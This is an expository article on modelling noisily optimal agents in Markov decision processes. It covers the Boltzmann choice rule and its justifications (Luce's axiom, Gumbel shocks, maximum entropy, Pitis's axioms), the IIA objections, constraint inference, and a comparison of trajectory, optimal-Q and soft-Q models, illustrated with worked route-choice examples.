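# Noisily Optimal Agents in Markov Decision Processes

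## Markov decision processes, discounted return and the need for a noise model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices, where each choice affects both what the agent gains now and which choices it will face later. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s, and engineers, economists and AI researchers now use it. Most of them specify a task and compute the best way to act. In the inverse problem, an observer watches an agent (the demonstrator) and tries to work out what the agent wants, or what prevents it from pursuing that goal more effectively.

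To reason backwards like this, the observer has to assume something about how well the demonstrator chooses. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator is noisily optimal, meaning it is more likely to choose better options than worse ones but does not always choose the best. Perfect optimality is a simpler assumption for planning, but an observer who assumes it cannot account for behaviour that contains even one mistake.

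### States, policies and trajectories

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s,a) for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Most definitions add a probability distribution over starting states. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. The robot's state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out, because someone then has to rescue it.

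The Markov condition is that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the modeler, who must include in the state everything about the past that affects the future. An observer rarely knows enough to do this fully, which is one reason other people's choices look random.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Together with the transition probabilities it generates a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. Chance picks the starting state s₀. The agent draws an action a₀ from its policy at s₀ and collects the reward R(s₀,a₀). The environment then draws the next state s₁ from P(·|s₀,a₀), the agent consults its policy again at s₁, and so on until the run ends. Each draw depends only on the current state and action, so the probability of a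 whole trajectory τ is a plain product, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write in this form:

P(τ) = P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The π factors describe the agent's choices, and the P factors describe how the world responds. If the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery and runs flat, the decision to search is evidence about the robot, but the flat battery is bad luck.

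### Discounted return and the two routes

To get the discounted return of a trajectory, multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay and add up the results:

R(τ) = R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the immediate reward, while one with γ close to 1 also gives weight to rewards far in the future. In tasks that never end, a γ below 1 also keeps the total discounted reward finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

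Suppose a traveller is at a fork, state F. The short route to the goal, G, passes through one intermediate state, A, and the long route passes through three, B₁, B₂ and B₃. Every move succeeds with certainty. Being at the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the trip, and all other rewards are zero. The traveller reaches the goal after 2 steps by the short route and after 4 by the long one. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the long route 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561. The difference of 1.539 is due entirely to delay.

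These figures depend on how rewards are assigned to time steps. Here the reward belongs to the state G, which the traveller occupies at time 2 or time 4. The textbook ties each reward to the move that brings it, so a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ only k−1 times, and the same two routes would be worth 9 and 7.29. The long route is worth 81% of the short one under either convention, but the difference between them grows from 1.539 to 1.71. The most common models of noisy choice depend on such differences, so comparing numbers from different papers takes some care.

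### Values and the Bellman equation

The value of a state under a policy, V_π(s), is the expected discounted return from s onwards for an agent who follows π. The Q-value, Q_π(s,a), is the expected discounted return from taking action a in s and following π after that. The Bellman equation expresses V_π(s) recursively, as the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

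V_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V_π(s′) ]

The expression in brackets is Q_π(s,a). For an agent who always picks the best action, a maximum over actions replaces the average:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

We can calculate the values at the fork F by working back from the goal G, which is worth 10. A is one step before G and is worth 9, so the Q-value of taking the short route is 8.1. On the long route, B₃ is worth 9, B₂ 8.1 and B₁ 7.29, so the Q-value of taking it is 6.561. The optimal value of F is the larger of the two Q-values, 8.1. If the traveller instead chooses by tossing a coin, the value of F is their average, about 7.33.

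The two Q-values at F are the same for the coin-tosser and the optimiser, because the traveller has a choice only at the fork. In longer tasks the two agents' Q-values differ, because an agent who will make mistakes later has a lower expected return.

### Why perfect optimality fails as a statistical model

The optimal traveller takes the short route with probability 1, so π(long|F) = 0. The probability of the long trip has π(long|F) as a factor, so it is also 0.

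Suppose an observer records 100 trips, 99 by the short route and one by the long. If the short route is strictly better and the traveller always acts optimally, the long trip has probability 0. The whole record then also has probability 0, because its probability is the product over the trips. This remains true if the observer changes the reward for reaching the goal from 10 to 50, or γ from 0.9 to 0.5. Assuming instead that the traveller prefers the scenery on the long route, or that the short route is closed, gives the 99 short trips probability 0. Every hypothesis on which one route is strictly better therefore gives the record probability 0, and the likelihood ratio between any two of these hypotheses is 0/0, which is undefined.

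The remaining explanation is that the traveller is indifferent between the two routes. If they are worth exactly the same, any mixture of them is optimal, and the easiest way to get a tie is to suppose that the traveller wants nothing at all. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention the degenerate case in which the reward function is zero everywhere and every policy is therefore optimal. So an observer who insisted on perfect optimality could conclude from one odd trip in a hundred that the traveller does not care about arriving, even though the other 99 trips make that absurd.

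Several fields face the same difficulty. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, call it statistical degeneracy. The optimal policy nearly always picks a single action in each state, yet different people in the same observed state do different things. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, a chapter on fitting models to experimental games, notes that a single decision inconsistent with a deterministic model makes the likelihood zero for every setting of the parameters.

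Sharp predictions can also differ greatly from real choices. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes the centipede game, in which two players pass a growing pot of money back and forth until one of them takes it. Standard theory predicts that the first player takes the pot at once, but in laboratory experiments fewer than 10% do. Goeree and colleagues conclude that a usable theory has to give every outcome a positive probability.

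A simple noise model for the traveller assumes that both routes are open and that the traveller takes the long one by mistake at some fixed rate. The record of 99 short trips and one long trip, in the order in which they happened, then has a probability of about 0.0037 if the rate is 1 in 100, and about 0.000003 if it is 1 in 10. Any particular record of 100 trips tends to have a small probability, but the first figure is about 1,250 times the second. The observer can therefore compare hypotheses, and one strange trip counts as a limited amount of evidence.

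A fixed error rate is crude because it makes a ruinous mistake as likely as a trivial one. Goeree and colleagues require serious errors to be rarer than minor ones. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) uses a model with this property, in which the expert is more predictable when the stakes are high and more random when the options are about equally good. The usual formula is the softmax, which makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its value.

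The noise can be interpreted in at least two ways. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust describe, the agent always chooses optimally, but its choices look random because it sees something the observer does not, such as a passing mood or a local detail. Others treat the noise as actual mistakes, which are to be expected when the optimal policy is too hard to compute. Sutton and Barto estimate that solving the Bellman equation for backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states, would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. An observer who sees only states and actions often cannot tell whether the noise comes from hidden information or from error.

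An observer can do without a noise model. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) assumes only that each demonstration's cost is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible cost. If cost is the number of steps, the long trip has twice the cost of the short one, and the method admits or excludes it depending on the tolerance. The observer doesn't have to guess how mistakes are distributed, which is an advantage when nobody knows. However, the method still treats a trip just outside the tolerance as impossible, and if the long trip falls within the tolerance, the method doesn't distinguish between an agent that takes it once in a hundred trips and one that takes it fifty times.

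Scobee and Sastry take the probabilistic approach and call the experts whose behaviour they interpret "noisily optimal". A follow-up, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021), uses nearly the same words for a simulated agent that crosses a grid and usually picks the better move.

### Constraints and the nominal MDP

Scobee and Sastry want to learn from behaviour what the demonstrator is unable or forbidden to do. They define a constraint as a set C of state-action pairs that the real system rules out although the observer's model allows them. To add a constraint to an MDP, one removes those actions from the states concerned:

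A_C(s) = all actions a in A(s) for which (s,a) is not in C

In the simplest case, removing state-action pairs leaves the rewards and transition probabilities unchanged. The nominal MDP is the observer's model before any such removal. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general car model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may have to stay below 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and its engine may be too weak to accelerate faster than 4 m/s². The first limit is legal and the second physical, but both enter the model as missing state-action pairs. A nominal MDP can also be a baseline that describes one system at a time when the observer understood it well. Any constraint found later is then a change from that baseline.

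Removing one action can force the removal of others. If a fallen tree blocks the way out of A, then A has no usable action left. A traveller who knows about the tree will not walk into a dead end, so the pair (F, short) must also be removed. Scobee and Sastry repeat this pruning until nothing more changes, which here leaves only the long route at the fork. The optimal value of F falls from 8.1 to 6.561, and the optimal traveller's probability of taking the long trip rises from 0 to 1.

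A constraint of this type is hard, meaning that no reward is large enough to justify violating it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) sets up the problem the same way, with a demonstrator who maximises expected discounted reward and satisfies an unknown constraint at every time step. Liu and colleagues also cover soft constraints, which only limit the average cost of violations.

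### Error, preference or closure

An observer who has the nominal model sees the traveller take the long route. The traveller may have made a mistake, the traveller may prefer the long route, or the short route may be closed. The preference need not be strong. A penalty of more than 1.71 at A would be enough, because 0.9 × 1.71 = 1.539, which is the whole advantage of the short route. If the traveller is a perfect optimiser, preference and closure both predict the long trip with probability 1, so observing more trips through the same fork cannot distinguish them.

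In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer takes the states, actions and transition probabilities as given and infers an agent's preferences by searching for a reward function that explains its behaviour. In constraint inference, the observer holds the reward function fixed and searches for missing actions. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers usually keep the two problems apart because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations. Most methods for inferring constraints therefore assume that the reward is known, which is often reasonable for a task like getting somewhere quickly. Where it is not, baseline behaviour can help. Scobee and Sastry first learned a reward function from people walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle from how people walked later.

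The choice between a penalty and a closure matters once conditions change. Liu and colleagues imagine an expert who always takes a path worth 9 when the shortest path is worth 10. Either a closure of the shortest path or a penalty on it of slightly more than 1, say 1 + η, would explain this. If the second path's value then falls to 9 − 2η, an agent facing the penalty switches to the shortest path, which is worth 9 − η after the penalty, while an agent facing the closure stays on the second path. Both explanations fit every demonstration, but an observer who picked the wrong one would mispredict the new behaviour.

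Even if the observer knows the reward, more than one constraint can explain the same behaviour. A barrier at the start of the short route and a fallen tree at A produce exactly the same trips. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual remedy of looking for the minimal set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely. But that likelihood depends on how often the traveller errs. Without an estimate of this error rate, the observer cannot judge whether ten long trips in a row are too many to be mistakes.

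## The Boltzmann choice rule and the arguments for it

The Boltzmann choice rule, or softmax, turns values into choice probabilities. An agent in state s chooses action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s,a′))

The exponential gives every action a positive weight, and dividing by the sum of the weights makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β controls how strongly differences in value affect the choice.

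At the fork F, with γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 8.1 and the long route 6.561. If β = 1, the weights are exp(8.1) ≈ 3,294 and exp(6.561) ≈ 707. The traveller therefore takes the short route with probability 3,294/4,001, or 82%, and the long route with probability 18%. Dividing one weight by the other shows that only the difference in value matters:

π(short|F) / π(long|F) = exp(β × 1.539) ≈ 4.66 when β = 1

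Adding 100 to both values would leave the probabilities unchanged, but changing β would alter them. At β = 0 both weights equal 1, so the traveller is equally likely to take either route. The traveller takes the long route on about 1% of trips at β = 3, and on about one trip in 4.8 million at β = 10. As β goes to infinity, the traveller becomes a perfect optimiser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this range, from pure chance to deterministic optimal choice, among the practical attractions of the rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of human feedback to robots as Boltzmann choices, also allows negative values of β, for an "anti-rational" agent who favours the worst option.

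### Costly errors and cheap ones

The fixed error rate of the previous section corresponds to ε-greedy choice, which engineers use to make a learning agent keep trying actions that have looked poor so far. In the version Rawat and Rust describe, the agent takes the best action with probability 1−ε and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. With only two routes, this rule is hard to tell apart from softmax, since ε = 0.18 gives almost the same probabilities as β = 1.

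Suppose the fork also leads to a dry riverbed, worth −10, where the traveller would probably break a leg. The ε-greedy traveller takes this path on 9% of trips, as often as the long route. A Boltzmann traveller with β = 1 takes it about once in 88 million trips.

The riverbed also changes how the ε-greedy traveller divides trips between the two sensible routes. The ratio of short to long trips rises from 82 to 18, or about 4.6, to 82 to 9, or about 9.1, because half of the errors are now trips along the riverbed. Under softmax the ratio stays at 4.66, however many other paths there are.

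### Why β means nothing without a reward scale

If the observer scores arrival at the goal as 100 instead of 10, both Q-values grow tenfold, so a traveller with β = 0.1 now takes the short route 82% of the time. In general, multiplying all rewards by a positive number α and dividing β by α leaves βQ unchanged, so every choice probability stays the same. An observer can therefore infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that claiming some level of noise is the right one is meaningless until the scale of the rewards is fixed.

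The timing of rewards can also change the scale. Under the textbook convention from the previous section, the two routes are worth 9 and 7.29, and an agent with β = 1 takes the short route with probability 85%. Lowering β to 0.9 brings that probability back to 82%.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between people. A second traveller who takes the short route 99% of the time may be three times as precise as the first, or may care three times as much about arriving. In *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a tutorial on the statistics of choice, Betancourt (2026) sets one agent's noise scale to 1 and measures the others relative to it. But these relative scales measure differences in precision only if the agents have the same rewards.

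Constraint inference fixes the reward function in advance, which also fixes the scale of the rewards. If arrival is assumed to be worth 10, the observer can estimate β. For example, the record of 99 short trips and one long trip is most probable when β is about 3. If the assumed rewards are wrong, the estimate of β will be wrong too.

### Luce's axiom

Many formulas favour better options over worse ones. The oldest argument for the exponential comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options become available. The economist Daniel McFadden, in a survey of early choice theory, *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), gives the consequence. Each option has a positive weight v, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total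 weight:

P(a) = v(a) / Σ_b v(b)

Deriving exponential weights requires another premise besides IIA, that the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their values. Without this premise, a traveller could use the values themselves as weights, taking the short route with probability 8.1/14.661, or 55%, and still satisfy IIA.

Write ψ(d) for the odds between two options whose values differ by d. If there are three options a, b and c, the odds of a against c must equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c. Therefore

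ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

If better options are always more likely, ψ is increasing, and the only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way are exponentials. So ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β, whose value the argument does not determine.

The premise about differences is reasonable if the zero point of the value scale is arbitrary, as it is in standard utility theory, but it is less obviously true of people. A traveller may care about saving five minutes on a ten-minute walk and ignore the same saving on a ten-hour drive, even if the observer's reward function counts every minute equally.

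The proof also needs three options. With two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies IIA, because there is no third option to create an inconsistency. So the fork F alone gives no reason to prefer softmax to, say, a formula based on the normal distribution.

### An agent who never errs

The same probabilities can come from a traveller who makes no mistakes. Suppose each route has an extra payoff, or shock, on each trip, such as shade on a hot day, which the traveller sees but the observer does not. The traveller adds each route's shock to its Q-value and takes the route with the higher total. This is a random utility model, an idea that McFadden traces to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s.

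Thurstone used normally distributed shocks, but McFadden showed that independent shocks with a common distribution produce Luce's formula only if the probability of a shock below y is exp(−exp(−y)), up to a change of scale. McFadden's survey calls this the Weibull distribution, but most authors now call it the Gumbel distribution. It has a single peak and a longer tail on the right. In the example, the traveller takes the long route whenever the long route's shock exceeds the short route's by more than 1.539, which happens 18% of the time with Gumbel shocks of scale 1. β is 1 divided by the scale of the shocks, so on this reading a high β means that the factors the observer doesn't see have little effect on the choice.

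The 18% might also be the share of a population that takes the long route. McFadden notes that one person who draws new tastes at every choice is formally equivalent to a population whose members have fixed but different tastes. If 100 people each pass the fork once, the 18 who take the long route may prefer it.

In 1987 John Rust extended the random utility model to sequences of choices by making the shocks part of the state that the agent observes. The model assumes that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and are independent from one step to the next. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that these assumptions are restrictive and that economists adopt them largely to keep the computation manageable. Normal shocks give no simple formula for the choice probabilities, and in 1976 McFadden considered them impractical for more than four options. Train (2012) writes in the textbook chapter *Logit*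 that softmax, which economists call logit, is the most widely used model of its kind partly because its formula is convenient.

Random utility with Gumbel shocks makes the same predictions as the Boltzmann rule, although *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* presents random utility as an alternative. The Gumbel argument also adds little independent support to Luce's argument, because assuming Gumbel shocks is another way of assuming IIA. Pitis cites the psychologist John Yellott, who showed in 1977 that with three or more options and independent additive shocks from a common distribution, IIA holds if and only if the shocks are Gumbel.

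### Entropy and the cost of information

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* derives the rule from the principle of maximum entropy. Suppose an observer knows only that the demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible by a certain amount. Many probability distributions fit this. The principle selects the most spread-out one, on the grounds that any other would assume information the observer doesn't have. This is the Boltzmann distribution. The shortfall determines β, and a larger shortfall means a lower β.

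For the traveller at F, a shortfall of 0.272 gives β = 1. But with two routes, the shortfall alone fixes the probabilities, since the worse route loses 1.539 and the traveller must therefore take it on 17.7% of trips. Like IIA, the entropy principle adds a constraint only when there are at least three options.

The paper also calls Boltzmann rationality equivalent to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. This claim is too strong, because the derivation doesn't show that satisficers choose by the Boltzmann rule. Someone who accepts any route worth at least 6 might take the short and long routes equally often, whatever the difference between them. The derivation replaces Simon's threshold for each option with a target for the average. The result is what an observer should assume when they know only that average.

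A different argument starts from the cost of finding out what the options are worth. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, consider an agent who can study the payoffs before choosing but has to pay for the information. The best strategy leads to choice probabilities of a more general form, which Pitis writes as

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(βQ(a))

where ∝ means "proportional to" and π₀(a) is a baseline weight, which here reflects what the agent believed beforehand. In an earlier version of the paper, McKay and Matejka (2011) found that ordinary softmax follows if the options look equivalent to the agent before any study.

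That condition is easy to violate. Suppose the traveller starts out leaning towards the long route, with π₀ equal to 0.2 for the short route and 0.8 for the long one. With β = 1, the traveller then takes the short route only 54% of the time. An observer who assumed ordinary softmax would estimate β at about 0.1 and conclude that the traveller hardly cares which route is better. Rawat and Rust add that the model covers a single choice. In a sequence of choices, the agent's beliefs would change, so the state would have to include them.

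### What Pitis adds

All these arguments give the probabilities of the two routes, but they disagree about how good it is to be at the fork. If long trips are mistakes, the value of F is the average return, 0.823 × 8.1 + 0.177 × 6.561 ≈ 7.83. If the traveller is responding to Gumbel shocks with mean zero, the value is log(exp(8.1) + exp(6.561)) ≈ 8.29. This is more than either route is worth on average, because the traveller takes the long route only on days when it is the better one. Applying the same formula in every state gives the soft Bellman equation:

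V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

The gap between 8.29 and 7.83 is the entropy of the traveller's choice divided by β. It is largest when the two routes are equally likely and shrinks to zero as the probability of taking one of them approaches 1. The gap also conflicts with expected utility theory. Under that theory's independence axiom, a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, so if the traveller's choice is a lottery between two routes, its value should be 7.83.

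Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice. The independence axiom applies when the environment picks the outcome, such as whether a road is flooded. Different axioms apply when the agent picks, including IIA for the policy, in the form that makes odds depend only on differences in value. Combined with the requirement that better actions get higher probability, this form of IIA implies softmax by the argument already given for Luce. Under a further monotonicity axiom, improving an option can never make the agent's situation worse.

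The new axiom is Value IIA. It requires the probability of an action to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. At the fork, losing the short route would reduce the value from 8.29 to 6.561, a loss of 1.73, and losing the long route would reduce it to 8.1, a loss of 0.19. The formula that links loss to probability is

π(a) = 1 − exp(−β × loss)

It correctly gives 82% for a loss of 1.73 and 18% for a loss of 0.19. Pitis proves that, with at least three actions, softmax and the soft Bellman equation are the only policy and value function that satisfy all the axioms. The proof also assumes that values at later choices enter the Bellman equation in the usual way.

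The new part of the argument relies mostly on Value IIA. The monotonicity axiom already excludes the average of 7.83, because the traveller would get 8.1 with the short route alone. But without Value IIA, the fork could still be worth exactly 8.1, the value of its best route, even though the traveller sometimes takes another one. Value IIA rules this out because removing either the long route or the riverbed would then leave the fork's value unchanged, yet softmax gives the long route 18% of trips and the riverbed almost none.

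Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption and shows that, given the other axioms, one can replace it with the condition that a small improvement in an action raises the agent's value in proportion to how often the agent takes that action. This condition is very close to the conclusion, because once we have softmax, adding up these small improvements leads directly to the log-sum-exp formula. The theorem is useful for identifying exactly what someone accepts by using the soft Bellman equation, but someone who doubts the equation will probably doubt the axiom too.

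The monotonicity axiom is also doubtful for a demonstrator who makes real mistakes. Opening the long route gives such a traveller a new way to go wrong, so a drop from 8.1 to 7.83 is expected. Pitis offers the axioms as advice for designing agents, not as a description of people, and admits that they don't explain why having a choice is valuable in itself.

### Buses, bicycles and paraphrases

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the main objection to IIA in 1960, soon after the axiom was proposed. He pointed out that IIA makes wrong predictions when some options are almost the same. In McFadden's example, people choose between a pony and a bicycle, each half the time, and then a second bicycle appears that differs only in colour. People who want a pony will still want one, so the pony should keep its half and the bicycles should get a quarter each, but under IIA all three get a third.

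The best-known version involves a car and a blue bus. If commuters are split evenly between them and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical, IIA implies that car use will fall from a half to a third. Betancourt notes that this could be right if the extra bus shortens waiting times, but a difference in colour alone should not reduce car use. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the one distinct answer 9%.

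*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested the objection on routes. Online participants chose a path through a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group saw the same grid with two more equally short paths on the right. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicts that only 23% of the second group will go left, but 41% did. The paper's own model, which divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are, predicts no change from 47.5%. The Boltzmann prediction was clearly too low, but with only 37 people in the second group, the experiment cannot show whether the extra paths had a small effect or none.

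Near-duplicates arise easily in an MDP because the observer decides how finely to divide the world. If the observer's map splits the long route into two paths around a tree, each worth 6.561, the predicted share of long trips at β = 1 rises from 18% to 30%, even though the traveller hasn't changed.

The usual reply is the nested logit model, which McFadden developed in the 1970s. The modeler sorts similar options into groups, or nests, and the agent chooses a nest and then an option within it. Each stage has its own rationality parameter, μ for choosing between nests and β_k for choosing within nest k. If μ and β_k are equal, the model reduces to softmax. If μ is smaller than β_k, similar options mostly take probability from each other. For the ten paraphrases and the distinct answer, the odds in favour of the paraphrases are 10 to the power μ/β_k. The paraphrases get 91% of the probability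 if this ratio is 1, 76% if it is one half, and close to 50% if it is near zero.

This fixes the problem in the examples, but someone must decide which options belong together. The right grouping is obvious for buses but much less so for thousands of overlapping paths across a grid. Betancourt also suggests leaving out options that are too similar to others, which requires the same judgement.

### What happens when an option disappears

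IIA also makes a prediction about closures. If option b disappears, the odds between the remaining options stay the same, so each remaining probability grows by the same factor:

P_new(a) = P_old(a) / (1 − P_old(b))

Suppose a third route at the fork reaches the goal in three steps and has a value of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. With β = 1, the traveller takes the short route on 60% of trips, the middle route on 27% and the long route on 13%. If a barrier closes the short route, the other two probabilities grow by a factor of about 2.5, to 67% and 33%. A Boltzmann demonstrator with a constraint behaves this way as long as the constraint doesn't change the values of the remaining actions.

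IIA predicts badly here too when some options are near-duplicates. Suppose half of commuters drive and a quarter take each of two identical buses. If the red bus stops running, its passengers should move to the blue one, but under IIA enough of them switch to driving to raise car use from a half to two thirds. Similarly, if the middle route runs alongside the short one for most of its length, nearly all travellers who find the short route closed may switch to the middle route, and the long route will gain much less than the formula predicts.

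An observer who has watched the fork only with every route open cannot check this. Betancourt explains that choices from a single set of options do not show how people substitute one option for another, so the observer needs data from before and after a closure, or from several forks that offer different routes.

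## From choice probabilities to whole trajectories

The traveller makes only one choice, at the fork F, on the way to the goal. In most tasks the agent makes a series of choices, and the value of each action depends on what the agent will do later. The Boltzmann rule therefore needs an extra assumption about how the agent expects to act in the future. The agent might expect to act optimally from then on, or to keep choosing noisily.

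Researchers use at least three models that differ on this point, and they call all three Boltzmann-rational. At F, a traveller with β = 1 takes the short route 82% of the time under all three models. When a second choice or a random event lies ahead, the option the agent usually takes can depend on the model.

### A softmax over whole trajectories

The trajectory model applies the Boltzmann rule once, to complete trajectories, as if the agent looked over every possible trip and picked one. In a deterministic MDP, where each action leads to a single known state, a trajectory τ with return R(τ) has probability

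P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z

Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(βR(τ′)) over every feasible trajectory τ′.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this model to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They looked for a probability distribution over routes with the same averages as the drivers' record, for example the same average miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. Many distributions do this, so they chose the one with the highest entropy, applying the previous section's argument to whole trips.

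The obvious way to sample from the model is to list all the trajectories and draw one in proportion to its weight. But an agent with four possible moves at every step has about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards instead:

1. Give every state at the final step a weight of 1.
2. One step earlier, multiply exp(β × reward) for each action by the weight of the state it leads to. Add up these action weights to get the weight of the state, and repeat until the first step.
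3. From the starting state, choose each action with probability equal to its weight divided by the weight of the state. Move to the next state and choose again.

On a grid of 81 squares, this takes 6,480 action weights for 20 moves.

### A softmax over optimal Q-values

Ramachandran and Amir proposed a different model in 2007 for Bayesian IRL, in which the observer starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it on the demonstrations. Their agent applies the Boltzmann rule separately in each state, using the optimal Q-values:

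π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ*(s,a′))

To sample a trajectory, one first solves the ordinary Bellman equation for Q*. One then draws an action in the starting state using the probabilities from this formula, lets the environment produce the next state, and repeats the process from there.

Q*(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. But the agent in this model draws its later actions from the same noisy rule, so it ignores its own future mistakes when it plans. Rawat and Rust call the Q* values the "hard Q" and contrast them with the "internally consistent" soft Q-values.

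### A softmax over soft Q-values

The soft-Q model also chooses one action at a time, but takes Q and V from the soft Bellman equation of the previous section, so that each Q-value already includes the soft value of the next state:

π(a|s) = exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)])

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived this form from a new version of the entropy principle in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), presents it as a general technique for settings where information arrives over time.

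To sample a trajectory, one again starts at the last step, where the Q-value of an action is just its reward. The log-sum-exp formula turns these Q-values into state values, which give the Q-values one step earlier, and so on back to the start. The agent then moves forward, drawing each action from π. If the task has no last step, one repeats the update until the values stop changing, as Gleave and Toyer explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Replacing the log-sum-exp with a maximum gives the ordinary algorithm for Q*, so programs for the optimal-Q and soft-Q models can differ by a single line.

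### Why the trajectory and soft-Q models can coincide

The trajectory model and the soft-Q model look quite different, but they give every trajectory the same probability if the task is deterministic and γ = 1. To prove this, take a trajectory that starts in s₀ and ends after a fixed number of steps. Under the soft-Q model, its probability is the product of its action probabilities:

P(τ) = exp(β[Q(s₀,a₀) − V(s₀)]) × exp(β[Q(s₁,a₁) − V(s₁)]) × …

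Since the next state is certain and there is no discounting, Q(s₀,a₀) = R(s₀,a₀) + V(s₁), and the same holds at each later step. The exponents therefore add up to

β[R(s₀,a₀) + V(s₁) − V(s₀) + R(s₁,a₁) + V(s₂) − V(s₁) + …]

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The value after the final step is 0. What remains is the sum of the rewards minus V(s₀):

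P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / exp(βV(s₀))

The denominator is the same for every trajectory from s₀, and the probabilities must add up to 1, so the denominator equals Z. An agent that picks one action at a time by soft Q-values therefore produces each trajectory with the same probability as an agent that picks a whole trajectory at once.

The proof uses both conditions. With γ below 1, V(s₁) appears once in full and once multiplied by γ, so the two terms no longer cancel. With random transitions, Q(s₀,a₀) contains the average value of the possible next states, which generally differs from the value of the state the agent reaches.

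### One good path or eight slightly worse ones

The optimal-Q model can differ from the other two even when nothing is random or discounted. Suppose a walker with β = 1 has two options. Option A leads to a single path worth 10. Option B leads to a second junction with eight paths worth 9 each.

Under the trajectory model, A has a weight of exp(10) ≈ 22,026 and the eight paths behind B have a combined weight of 8 × exp(9) ≈ 64,825, so the walker chooses A 25% of the time. The soft-Q model gives the same probability. In that model, the soft value of the second junction is log(8 × exp(9)) = 9 + log 8 ≈ 11.08, which is higher than the value of any path in the example. The optimal-Q model uses only the value of the best path for each option, 10 for A and 9 for B, so the walker chooses A 73% of the time.

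If the walkers follow the soft-Q model and an observer fits the optimal-Q model to their first choices, the best estimate of β is about −1.08, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the walkers prefer worse paths. The models' predictions get closer as β rises, because the difference in value then outweighs the number of paths. At β = 3, the trajectory and soft-Q models give A a probability of 72%, and the optimal-Q model gives it 95%.

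Ziebart and colleagues thought the optimal-Q model was wrong about such cases. Their example has three equally good paths between two places. Two of the paths share their first stretch, and the third branches off at once. The trajectory model gives each path a third of the trips. The optimal-Q model gives half the trips to the separate path and a quarter to each of the others, and its percentages change for the return journey. This happens because it compares a path only with the alternatives at each junction, not with paths that branched off earlier. Researchers who work on sequence models call this label bias.

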